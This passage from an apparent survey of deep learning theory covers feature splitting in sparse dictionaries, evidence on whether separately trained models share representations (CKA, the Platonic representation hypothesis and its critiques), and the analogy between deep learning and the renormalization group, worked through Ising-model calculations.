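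But PCA is a fairly weak baseline, because its directions have to be perpendicular and can rotate a lot when two of them have nearly equal variance. The test shows that sparse dictionaries are more stable than PCA, but they could be stable because the texts share topics, even if the model doesn't build its vectors from atoms. Some of the collections also overlap, since the full one contains the texts of the other four.

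The most surprising prediction is that splitting should reverse as the dictionary grows. Take a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one latent for the family learns roughly "pet". With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires for all pets. With three, it can learn each atom separately, and the "pet" latent returns. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in the Gemini model for texts beginning with the letter "a". The table shows how often the "a" latent fired on texts with each of four two-letter beginnings.

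| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents fired on most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" texts. The largest dictionary had both these narrower latents and the broad one. Its latents for different beginnings were also almost perpendicular, whereas tiling would have made them more parallel. Their median similarity was 0.008, compared with 0.144 in the dictionary with about 32,000 latents.

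But k also changed, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the higher k, the "a" latent no longer disappeared temporarily. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active latents. This fits the pet example, because "pet plus dog" describes a dog with one active latent, while separate atoms need two. Their conclusion also means that researchers need to know the right k before they can use a dictionary to find atoms, and the theory doesn't specify it.

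The theory doesn't predict how many latents should persist either, because C and the frequencies of the atoms are unknown. A result of 40 percent would have fitted it about as well as 70 percent. It predicts the direction of effects but not their size. So far, Peng and colleagues have tested these predictions on vectors for whole texts, not on the token-by-token representations inside a language model, where most of the evidence for instability comes from.

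## Whether different models learn the same representations

In Peng and colleagues' theory, each model has its own true list of features. Separately trained models might also have many of the same features, or at least arrange their inputs in similar ways. Simon and colleagues count such agreement among five signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging. Researchers have looked for this agreement in four places.

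| What two models might share | How researchers check |
|---|---|
| Neurons | Correlate the activations of single neurons on the same inputs |
| Features | Train a sparse autoencoder on each model and match latents that fire on the same inputs |
| Geometry | Compare which inputs each model places close together |
| Algorithm | Work out how each network computes its answers |

Two models that match on one measure of similarity may not match on another. For example, rotating a model's representations can change every neuron's activations but preserves the distances between inputs.

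### Neurons

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues trained several copies of an image classifier from different random starting parameters and paired neurons across the copies whose activations correlated most strongly. Some neurons had a close counterpart in every copy, while others had none. Sometimes a group of neurons in one network spanned about the same subspace as a group in another, although the individual neurons didn't match.

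In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed universality as a general claim that similar features, and similar connections between them, form across models and tasks. Their best examples were curve-detecting neurons, which they found in several well-known image models. They called the claim speculative, and a few examples couldn't show how common such neurons are.

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 language models that differed only in their random seed. They correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the other models over 100 million tokens, and found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had consistent counterparts. This is strong evidence against universal neurons but weak evidence against universal features, because a neuron that responds to a mixture of features will have no counterpart if another model mixes the same features differently.

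### Algorithms

Comparing algorithms requires understanding each network completely, so researchers use small networks and mathematical tasks. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues trained networks to combine the elements of finite groups, such as the permutations of five objects. They concluded that all the networks used one general method, which replaces each element with a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The matrices a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied with the random seed. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later disputed the general method, arguing that networks they examined, which were trained on permutations, used a different algorithm.

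Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found two algorithms for modular addition, also in 2023. Both start by placing the numbers on a circle. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the first algorithm multiplies sines and cosines to add the angles:

cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The second averages the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, which is half their sum. The midpoints of 1 and 11, of 2 and 10 and of 5 and 7 all lie on the line from 12 to 6, because each pair adds up to 12, so the network can get the sum from the line the midpoint is on. This fails for opposite numbers such as 3 and 9, whose midpoint is the centre of the clock, so the network needs several circles with different spacings.

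Small changes in architecture or training settings determined which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran both in parallel. Finding the same circle in two networks therefore doesn't show that they compute in the same way.

### Measuring shared geometry

The vectors of two models aren't directly comparable, because their dimensions differ in meaning and often in number. Researchers therefore run both models on the same inputs and compare the relations between inputs. For each model they subtract the average vector and compute a kernel K, the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each read as one long list:

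CKA = Σ K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / (|K_A| |K_B|)

One common measure of the similarity between two models' representations doesn't change when one model's vectors are rotated or rescaled. The other, nearest-neighbour overlap, is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs.

Suppose three models represent a black cat, a white cat, a black car and a white car as (p, q), (p, −q), (−p, q) and (−p, −q). The size of p determines how far apart cats and cars are, and q does the same for black and white.

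| Model | p | q | Black cat's row of the kernel | Black cat's nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 10, 8, −8, −10 | white cat |
| B | 1.1 | 1 | 2.21, 0.21, −0.21, −2.21 | white cat |
| C | 1 | 1.1 | 2.21, −0.21, 0.21, −2.21 | black car |

One row is enough to calculate CKA because the other rows contain the same numbers in a different order. CKA is 47.56 / (18.11 × 3.14) = 0.84 for A and B, and 0.98 for B and C. But with k = 1, the neighbour overlap is 1 for A and B and 0 for B and C. A slight change in distances can therefore change every point's nearest neighbour, even though a larger change can leave them all the same.

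### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, tasks and kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Earlier evidence included "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of image models. In other work, researchers connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map, and the combined network still performed well.

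Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models and found that the ones that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to image models and the captions to language models. For each image and its caption, they measured what fraction of the ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models, using the best-matching pair of layers. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the image models. The overlap reached only 0.16, where chance would give about 0.01 and perfect agreement would give 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

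*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests three causes of convergence. First, training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work well for all of them. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists. Third, training favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* provides some controlled evidence for the first cause. Networks trained on single tasks had geometries as different as threads, surfaces and scattered fragments, while networks trained on different combinations of tasks became increasingly similar, as measured by CKA.

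"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" derives convergence in an idealized world, for networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In the best such network, the dot product of two observations' representations equals their pointwise mutual information (PMI), which word2vec approximates for words, plus a constant. If every event has exactly one image and one caption, two images co-occur as often as their captions do, so an image network and a text network learn the same kernel. Theorists have also proved that deep linear networks converge on the same representations, and others trace shared geometry to symmetries in the data.

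The one-to-one assumption is false for real images and captions. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Huh and colleagues accept this and expect models to agree only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. Consistent with this, they found that more detailed captions brought language models closer to image models. But detailed captions would also help if the similarity came only from the habits of the people who photograph and describe things on the internet, so the result doesn't show that the models are converging on reality.

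### Translation without paired texts

If two models arrange texts in the same shape, we should be able to fit one arrangement onto the other without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) for models that turn whole texts into vectors. They took vectors from two models for two separate sets of a million passages and trained a translator between them. The translator maps both models' vectors into a shared space and back out.

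Training penalizes the translator if a second network can distinguish translated vectors from real ones, if translating a vector into the other model's space and back doesn't recover the original, or if translation changes the dot products between vectors. Jha and colleagues then tested whether a text's translated vector was closer to the target model's vector for that text than to its vectors for 8,191 other texts.

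| From | To | Correct without translation | Correct after translation | Correct on medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | Granite | 0% | 99% | 51% |
| Granite | GTE | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| GTR | E5 | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| GTE | Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results for GTR and Granite are remarkable because the two models have different architectures and their original vectors are unrelated. The perfect score for GTE and Stella is much less significant, because both are built on the language model BERT and their vectors matched before any translation. The training texts came from web searches and Wikipedia, so the results on medical records show how far the shared geometry extends beyond them. For GTR and E5, the translated vectors still had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 with the correct vectors, but they almost never identified the right record. The translator apparently placed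 the vectors in the region for medical texts but did not reproduce the arrangement within it.

The training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues chose the best of several attempts. The experiment is good evidence that text models share a detailed geometry on familiar material. It doesn't test convergence between text and images, because all the models were trained to embed text.

### Correcting for width and depth

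Larger models can also score higher when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons for this. One is width. If we shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, CKA doesn't fall to zero. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its average over all shuffles of N inputs as

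√(D_A D_B) / (N − 1)

where D is a model's effective dimension, the square of the sum of the kernel's eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is 0.01 for two models of effective dimension 10 and 0.20 for two of effective dimension 200. For nearest-neighbour overlap, chance is k/(N − 1) regardless of the models' width. The other reason is depth, because the best of many pairs of layers will score well by luck, and deeper models have more pairs.

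Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs many times and repeating the whole measurement each time, including the search for the best layers. They took the score τ that only 5 percent of shuffles exceed and rescaled the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive to small distances showed no agreement after the correction.

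They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because models with identical distances would also have identical neighbours.

The correction can be too strong. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with an image model and a threshold of 0.10, while a larger model has a CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.30. The corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, so the smaller model now ranks higher. Shi, Han and colleagues found that the threshold depends on the layers with the largest effective dimension, even if the best real match is in other layers. They used rank correlations to measure how closely CKA tracked model size in four families of language models.

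| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its sign after correction in all four families. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. That seems right, but their results also give a reason to distrust such trends in general. In the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with size when they first clipped extreme activations, as Huh and colleagues had done. Without clipping, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend.

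### How fine the agreement is

In a collection of 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1 percent, which may not be very near. A picture of a red car and its caption might both have another car as their nearest neighbour only because the collection contains no other cars. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million image-caption pairs. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours of images and those of their captions fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours along with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1 percent, the agreement between images and text stayed the same.

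Shi, Han and colleagues found that, with k = 10 and between 256 and 16,384 images, the overlap fell roughly as a power of the number of images.

| Pair of models | Typical exponent |
|---|---|
| Two Pythia models with different seeds | −0.01 |
| Two image models | −0.21 |
| An image model and a language model | −0.57 |
| Chance | −1.00 |

The exponent is fitted and depends on the pair of models, but it is more informative than a single overlap score. It suggests that models trained on the same kind of data agree down to fine details, while image and language models mostly agree on broad categories. It also resolves much of the conflict between the studies, because Gröger and colleagues measured agreement only at the coarse scale.

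The representations of language and image models may not converge as the models improve. Huh and colleagues had found that better language models agreed more with image models, and Koepke and colleagues tested whether newer language models continued this trend. When they ranked the models by reasoning and knowledge tests, the old trend line predicted the new models' agreement with image models worse than a constant would have. When they ranked the models by text prediction, which is closer to the original measure, the trend partly continued. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words.

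You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the agreement extends beyond local structure. For each model, they linked all the inputs by the shortest possible network, called a minimum spanning tree, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after correction. The agreement weakened and the trend flattened when the researchers gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed between the models. But the tree is a poor measure of global structure because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues found that these links make up about 88 percent of those shared.

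### Why neighbours might agree when distances don't

Training doesn't always determine the distances within a representation. A linear network that compresses its input and reconstructs it can stretch its representation in any direction, as long as its last layer undoes the stretching. Shi, Han and colleagues proved that without weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, two runs of such a network keep different geometries however much data they are trained on. In their simulations without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours or distances at any sample size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. In ordinary image networks, neighbours agreed in all 96 pairs of runs even without weight decay, which is more agreement than this theory suggests.

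They also derived a case in which two networks give each input exactly the same neighbours but different distances. The networks learn from the same pairs of related observations, but with different loss functions. With enough data, a squared distance D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a constant of the first loss. The formula compresses large distances without changing their order. This doesn't explain the differences between real image and language models. Relating their distances by any order-preserving curve, instead of a straight line, accounted for only about 0.1 percent more of the difference. Most of the difference is in which inputs are farther apart.

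Superposition offers another explanation. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, considered two models that represent exactly the same n features in m dimensions, but with independent random directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, CKA is about

m / (m + n)

With 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, the two models score only 0.09, although a suitable decoder could recover identical features from both if few are active at once. By the same calculation, two models with 500 dimensions and 1,000 features each score 0.17 even if they share only half of those features. The models with less in common score higher because they compress their features less. Shuffling the inputs doesn't correct for this, since it removes only the similarity due to chance and leaves the distortion due to overlapping directions.

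The formula probably exaggerates the effect in real models. Prieto and colleagues found that features that occur together tend to share directions, so two models trained on similar data should have correlated rather than independent directions.

If superposition hides shared features, comparing autoencoder latents should reveal them. Liu and colleagues tested this on the image models DINO and CLIP and found that one model's latents usually predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. But they had trained the autoencoders partly to reconstruct each model from the other's latents, which favours this result. There were also twice as many latents as activation dimensions, which gives a linear prediction more inputs.

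Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained sparse autoencoders on a wide range of image and text models and found that the latents usually agreed better across models than the original vectors did. They explain this with a version of the sparse-sum hypothesis in which an input has the same features in every model, but the features' strengths and directions differ between models. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two inputs depends mainly on how many features they share. Inputs that share many features are then neighbours in every model, while exact distances vary with the strengths. Matching individual latents is harder, because even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different ones. A failure to match latents between models may therefore be due to the autoencoders rather than the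 models.

Bangachev and colleagues also compared language models with text-embedding models on single English words. The more common the word, the more the models agreed on its nearest neighbours. Their disagreement fell roughly with the square root of the word's frequency, just as the error of an average falls with the square root of the sample size. This is expected if each model estimates the same statistics from a limited amount of text.

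## The renormalization group analogy

Universality can mean shared exponents as well as shared features and geometry. Physicists can explain shared exponents with the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages out fine detail and tracks how the laws for the remaining variables change. A deep network also seems to turn fine detail into broader features, layer by layer, so some researchers have proposed that deep learning is a form of renormalization. If it were, theorists might be able to derive the exponents of neural networks instead of fitting them. The evidence for this general claim is poor, but narrower applications of the method have led to derivations.

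### One step on a chain of spins

The Ising model is a simplified magnet made of spins, each of which is +1 or −1. In one dimension the spins form a chain, and the probability of a configuration is proportional to

e^(K s₁s₂) × e^(K s₂s₃) × e^(K s₃s₄) × …

The coupling K is the strength of the interaction between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature. When K is large, the magnet is cold and neighbouring spins usually point the same way.

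To renormalize the chain, divide it into blocks of two spins, keep one spin from each block and sum over the possible values of the other. The spin s₂ appears only in the first two factors. Summing them over s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives e^(2K) + e^(−2K) if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. Both results equal a constant times e^(K′ s₁s₃), provided that

e^(2K′) = (e^(2K) + e^(−2K)) / 2

The remaining spins therefore form another Ising chain, with coupling K′. Neighboring spins are now two units apart, so we finish the step by rescaling, counting this distance as one unit. The new chain then has the same form as the old one, and we can repeat the step.

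An equivalent form of the rule is tanh K′ = tanh² K. Starting from K = 1, repeated steps reduce the coupling to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01, so the chain looks hotter as we remove more detail. This sequence is the flow of the coupling. A fixed point is a value that the step leaves unchanged. The only fixed points here are K = 0, where the spins are independent, and K = ∞, where they all agree. Every finite K flows to 0, which is why the chain has no phase transition above zero temperature.

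### Fixed points and shared exponents

Spins on a square lattice do have a phase transition. Summing over half of them creates new interactions between more distant spins and among groups of four, so the calculation requires an approximation. Funai and Giataganas (2018), in *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning*, use one that keeps a single coupling:

K′ = (3/8) ln cosh 4K, where cosh x = (e^x + e^(−x)) / 2

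This recursion has a third fixed point at K = 0.507, where the lattice looks statistically the same at every scale, with clusters of aligned spins of all sizes. If K starts slightly below this value, it flows to 0, and if it starts slightly above, it flows to infinity.

The slope of the formula at this fixed point is 1.449, so each step multiplies a small distance from it by 1.449. This one number determines an exponent. The correlation length ξ is roughly the distance over which spins influence one another. Removing half the spins of a plane increases their spacing by a factor of √2, so ξ, counted in spacings, shrinks by the same factor. If multiplying the distance from the fixed point by 1.449 always divides ξ by √2, then

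ξ ∝ |K − 0.507|^(−ν), with ν = ln √2 / ln 1.449 = 0.93

The exact exponent is 1, and the exact critical coupling is 0.441. The approximation is therefore off by 7 percent for the exponent and 15 percent for the coupling, with nothing fitted to measurements.

Real materials have many more couplings. *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, 2016) gives an example in which averaging over blocks of b by b pixels multiplies coupling number i by b^(2−2i). With b = 2, coupling 0 grows fourfold per step, coupling 1 stays the same and coupling 2 shrinks to a quarter. After five steps, coupling 2 is about a thousand times smaller. Physicists call growing couplings relevant and shrinking ones irrelevant.

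Two materials can differ in any number of irrelevant couplings and still approach the same fixed point. The relevant couplings are the ones an experimenter has to tune to reach the critical point, such as a magnet's temperature and magnetic field or a fluid's temperature and pressure. Critical exponents depend only on the flow near the fixed point, so a magnet and a fluid can share them. Their critical temperatures differ because critical temperature depends on all the couplings.

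### An exact mapping

Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, connected renormalization with restricted Boltzmann machines. These networks learn from examples without labels. The visible units v contain the data, and the hidden units h are meant to summarize them. All units are +1 or −1, and connections run only between the two layers. The machine gives each combination the probability

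p(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h)) / Z

where the energy E is a weighted sum of the units and of the products v_i h_j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the machine generates visible patterns about as often as they occur in the data. To build a deep network, researchers train a second machine on the hidden units of the first.

On the physics side, the mapping uses an approximate method due to Leo Kadanoff. Suppose the visible spins have energy H(v). Kadanoff linked them to a smaller number of hidden spins through a function T(v, h), then summed over the visible ones:

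e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v, h) − H(v))

This defines the coarse-grained description, an energy H′ for the hidden spins. Ideally the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of e^(−H) over all configurations, stays the same. The trace condition guarantees this by requiring that e^(T(v, h)), summed over h, equals 1 for every v.

Mehta and Schwab set T = H − E. The formula then becomes

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(−E(v, h))

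Apart from the factor Z, the right-hand side is the machine's probability for h, so the hidden units and Kadanoff's hidden spins have the same energy function. If the trace condition also holds, the machine reproduces the data exactly.

The algebra is correct, but it shows little because it works for any energy function E. Suppose the M hidden units are coin flips, independent of the data. Then e^T is 2^(−M) for every combination, the trace condition holds and the visible patterns have the right probabilities, yet the hidden units contain no information about them. De Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng (2019), in *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?*, give a similar counterexample. Mehta and Schwab themselves also note that training a Boltzmann machine reduces the mismatch between two probability distributions, while Kadanoff's method reduces the error in the free energy.

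They also trained a network with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units on 40-by-40 Ising configurations slightly above the critical temperature. The network had no information about which spins were neighbours, but each hidden unit became connected to a compact patch of spins. The patches grew from layer to layer, like Kadanoff's blocks.

However, Mehta and Schwab had chosen the fourfold reduction between layers, and a penalty on the weights kept units from connecting to everything. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so a unit with few connections does best when they all go to one patch. The experiment shows that the network learned which spins are close together, but not that the couplings change from layer to layer as renormalization predicts.

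### Who decides what is relevant

In an early draft, Lin and Tegmark challenged the mapping with an example that preserves the free energy but changes the probabilities of the visible patterns. Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*, replied that the example violates the trace condition, which is stricter than preserving the free energy, and acknowledged that a misprint in their original paper had made the two conditions seem equivalent. Their reply answers the counterexample, but they chose not to comment on the draft's other claims about renormalization and neural networks.

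The more serious objection, from Lin and colleagues, is that renormalization only makes sense once somebody has specified which features matter. To predict whether Alice will burn her finger in a liquid, you need little more than its temperature, and you can ignore the positions of some 10²³ particles. Physicists usually want to predict large-scale properties, so they average out small-scale ones. In machine learning, labels can specify what matters, so Lin and colleagues compare renormalization to supervised learning, whereas a restricted Boltzmann machine has no labels. They add that the trace condition doesn't help, because any two systems that don't interact satisfy it, and one could then claim that "a cat in a thermal bath is a renormalized dog".

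The objection is convincing against the claim that unsupervised learning is renormalization, but a particular unsupervised network may still keep the large-scale features. Lin and colleagues mention an exception from quantum physics, a method called MERA, whose solutions define a renormalization flow because of the special structure of its tensor network. For ordinary neural networks, researchers have to measure whether such a flow exists.

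### Tests on Ising data

In *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018) trained Boltzmann machines on 10-by-10 Ising configurations at 25 temperatures from 0 to 6. They then gave a trained machine a new configuration, computed the hidden units, reconstructed the visible ones from them, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. A second network, trained on configurations labelled by temperature, estimated the temperature of the reconstructions.

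With 64 hidden units, the measured temperature approached the critical value of 2.27, whether the flow started from a perfectly ordered configuration or a very hot one. Under renormalization, by contrast, the temperature moves away from the critical point. The result was the same when the two temperatures nearest the critical one were left out of training. Iso and colleagues conjectured that critical configurations attract the flow because they contain clusters of all sizes, and so combine the features of every temperature. With 225 hidden units, the flow passed the critical point and continued towards infinite temperature.

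Funai and Giataganas added a magnetic field, which removes the critical point. The flow still approached configurations close to those with the highest specific heat (the energy needed to raise the temperature by one unit). Without a field, the specific heat peaks at the critical temperature. They concluded that the machine may detect the peak in specific heat rather than a fixed point of renormalization.

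The explanation may be even simpler. Veiga and Vicente (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, trained restricted Boltzmann machines on datasets that contained no information about the lattice. One dataset came from the mean-field approximation, in which each spin responds only to the average of the others. Another contained only perfectly ordered and completely random configurations.

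| Training data | Where the measured temperature goes |
|---|---|
| Ising, temperatures 0 to 6 | 2.27 |
| Ising, temperatures 4 to 6 | towards infinity |
| Ising, temperature 0 only | towards 0 |
| Mean-field approximation | 2.27 |
| Only ordered and random configurations | 2.27 |

The machines in the last two rows could not have learned the critical temperature of a square lattice, because only the thermometer was trained on data from that lattice. The thermometer reads a wide range of partly ordered configurations as critical. On the 10-by-10 lattice, the magnetization (the size of the average spin) settled at about 0.65 with Ising data and 0.55 with mean-field data, but the thermometer read near 2.27 in both cases. It still read near 2.27 when Veiga and Vicente replaced the trained weights at every step with random ones from a similar distribution. A flow towards 2.27 is therefore very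 weak evidence that a machine has learned scale invariance.

De Mello Koch and colleagues used a more demanding test. At the critical point, the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls as r^(−2Δ), with Δ = 1/8. Correlations of a second quantity, each spin multiplied by the sum of its neighbours, follow the same formula with Δ = 1. Ordinary simulations on a 10-by-10 lattice gave 0.126 and 1.02, so the lattice was large enough for the test. The machine's configurations reproduced the first value of Δ, but estimates of the second did not converge.

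De Mello Koch and colleagues interpret this as agreement at large scales and disagreement at small ones. The first exponent is also easier to match, because r^(−1/4) falls by only a third between distances of 1 and 5, while r^(−2) falls by 96%. They add that the number of spins stays constant during repeated reconstruction, so there is no obvious coarse-graining.

Stacked machines looked more like renormalization. De Mello Koch and colleagues used a stack to reduce 1,024 spins to 256 units and then 64, and compared the result with two rounds of averaging over blocks of four. In both cases, each final unit correlated with a local patch of the original spins, and the patches had similar profiles. In a larger test, some hidden units responded to several separate patches, which block averaging wouldn't produce. Such comparisons also depend on knowing which inputs are neighbours, which is clear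 for a magnet but not for most kinds of data.

### Technical uses

Other researchers use renormalization as a calculation, without claiming that learning in general is an instance of it. In 2018, Maciej Koch-Janusz and Zohar Ringel used neural networks to find the right coarse-graining for a physical system. Their hidden units summarize a block of spins while keeping as much information as possible about distant spins. This answers the objection about relevance by explicitly defining a feature of the block as relevant if it helps predict those distant spins. They used the resulting renormalization flow to calculate a critical exponent of the Ising model. *Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018) instead uses reversible networks called normalizing flows, so each step can separate fine detail from coarse without losing either.

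Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, working with Boris Hanin, treat depth as the direction of the flow in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). Take a very wide network with random starting weights and no biases, and let q be the mean squared input to a neuron. In a ReLU network each layer changes q to

q′ = (c/2) q

where c is the variance of the weights multiplied by the width. At c = 2, q stays the same at every depth. At c = 1.8, it falls by a factor of about 200 over 50 layers. The critical value of c therefore tells engineers how to choose the starting weights.

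For a tanh activation function, the critical value is c = 1, and for small q the rule becomes q′ ≈ q − 2q². In deep layers, q then falls as 1/(2l), where l is the layer number. For a sine function, the rule is q′ ≈ q − q², and q falls as 1/l. Both decays have the exponent −1 but different constants, as expected for members of the same universality class, and Roberts and Yaida classify the two functions this way. These exponents are derived mathematically, but they describe untrained networks, before the data have shaped any features. Finite-width networks also need corrections, which grow with the ratio of depth to width.

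In 2024, Jessica Howard and colleagues applied renormalization to Gaussian processes, the statistical models that certain neural networks become as their width goes to infinity. These models treat the function to be learned as a sum of patterns with different variances. A limited dataset can't determine the patterns with very small variance, so Howard and colleagues average over them. In simple cases, this only adds to the noise. For example, if the noise has variance 0.01 and the removed patterns contribute 0.04, the remaining model has a noise variance of 0.05. The amount of data sets the scale. Relevance has a definite meaning here because the patterns that remain are the ones the model can learn. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) applies the same approach to deep networks and scaling laws.

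Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise, have a more direct connection to renormalization. In 2023, Jordan Cotler and Semon Rezchikov noted that some exact forms of renormalization are diffusion processes that erase fine detail before large-scale structure. A model trained to reverse such a process generates the large-scale structure of a physical system first and then adds detail. The correspondence holds because the designer chooses the noise to produce it, so it doesn't imply that other networks renormalize their inputs.

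### Proposals for interpretability

Interpretability researchers want a principled way to ignore most of a network's details. In *Opportunity Space*, Greenspan (2025) outlines a programme developed with Dmitry Vaintrob and Lucas Teixeira at the research organization PIBBSS. One idea is to model the source of the training data as a physical system and renormalize it, which would show what structure the data contain independently of any network. Another is to treat the network's activations as the statistical system.

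*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) develops this into a research agenda and identifies a danger in it. A coupling that is irrelevant at one fixed point may be relevant at another nearby, so setting it to zero can change the whole flow. For interpretability, this would mean that a feature with little effect on ordinary inputs might matter a great deal on unusual ones. To discard small features safely, researchers would need to know which fixed point the network is near, and nobody has yet identified one for a language model.

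Some recent work still defends the broader claim. *Interpreting FCDNNs via RG on Exponential Family* (2026) proposes that the structure and training of fully connected networks renormalize the input data. *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group* (2022) offers a theorem for the one-dimensional Ising model, in which training drives the coupling to 0, as renormalization does. But any process that destroys the correlations between spins ends at a coupling of 0. To show that training follows the same path as renormalization, one would also have to compare the intermediate couplings. For example, renormalizing by repeatedly removing every other spin takes the coupling from 1 to 0.66, 0.35 and then 0.11.

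### What a real correspondence would need

A renormalization group theory of trained networks would have to start with a scale, which in a magnet is distance. For a language model, the scale could be depth in the network, distance between words, or the variance of patterns in the data, and these choices may lead to different theories.

The theory would also need a flow, meaning a rule that turns a description at one scale into a description of the same form at the next. Depth is a difficult choice of scale because renormalization applies the same rule at every step, whereas each layer of a trained network usually has its own weights. A theorist would have to show that some simpler description, such as q in the random network, still follows one rule from layer to layer.

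If that rule has a fixed point, its slopes there determine which differences between networks grow and which disappear. The slopes should also give the exponents without a fit to measurements, as the slope of 1.449 gave 0.93 for the square lattice. Networks with different architectures that flow to the same fixed point should share those exponents, and changing a relevant coupling should move a network away from the fixed point by a predictable amount. Any proposed universality class of language-model scaling would have to pass this test, since similar fitted exponents could have many other causes.

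## Whether scaling exponents come from geometry or from data

A language model's loss falls roughly as a power of its size, and theorists have two main explanations. In the data account, predicting text requires a few common features or skills and a long tail of rare ones, and larger models learn more of the rare ones. In the geometric account, even a small model represents nearly all the features, but their directions overlap and interfere, and a wider model has less of this interference. The exponent should differ between kinds of text if it comes from the data, but should be much the same for all of them if it comes from geometry.

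### Learning the common features first

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, which divides what a network can learn into discrete pieces called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a rule of grammar. The network has either learned it or not, and it learns the most frequently needed quanta first. Suppose that text requires quantum i with a frequency proportional to i^(−α), and that a network has room for m quanta. Its remaining loss comes from all the others:

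Σ_{i>m} i^(−α) ≈ m^(−(α−1)) / (α − 1)

The same sum gave the error of a sparse autoencoder with missing latents, but the exponent of the frequencies was 1 + α there and is α here.

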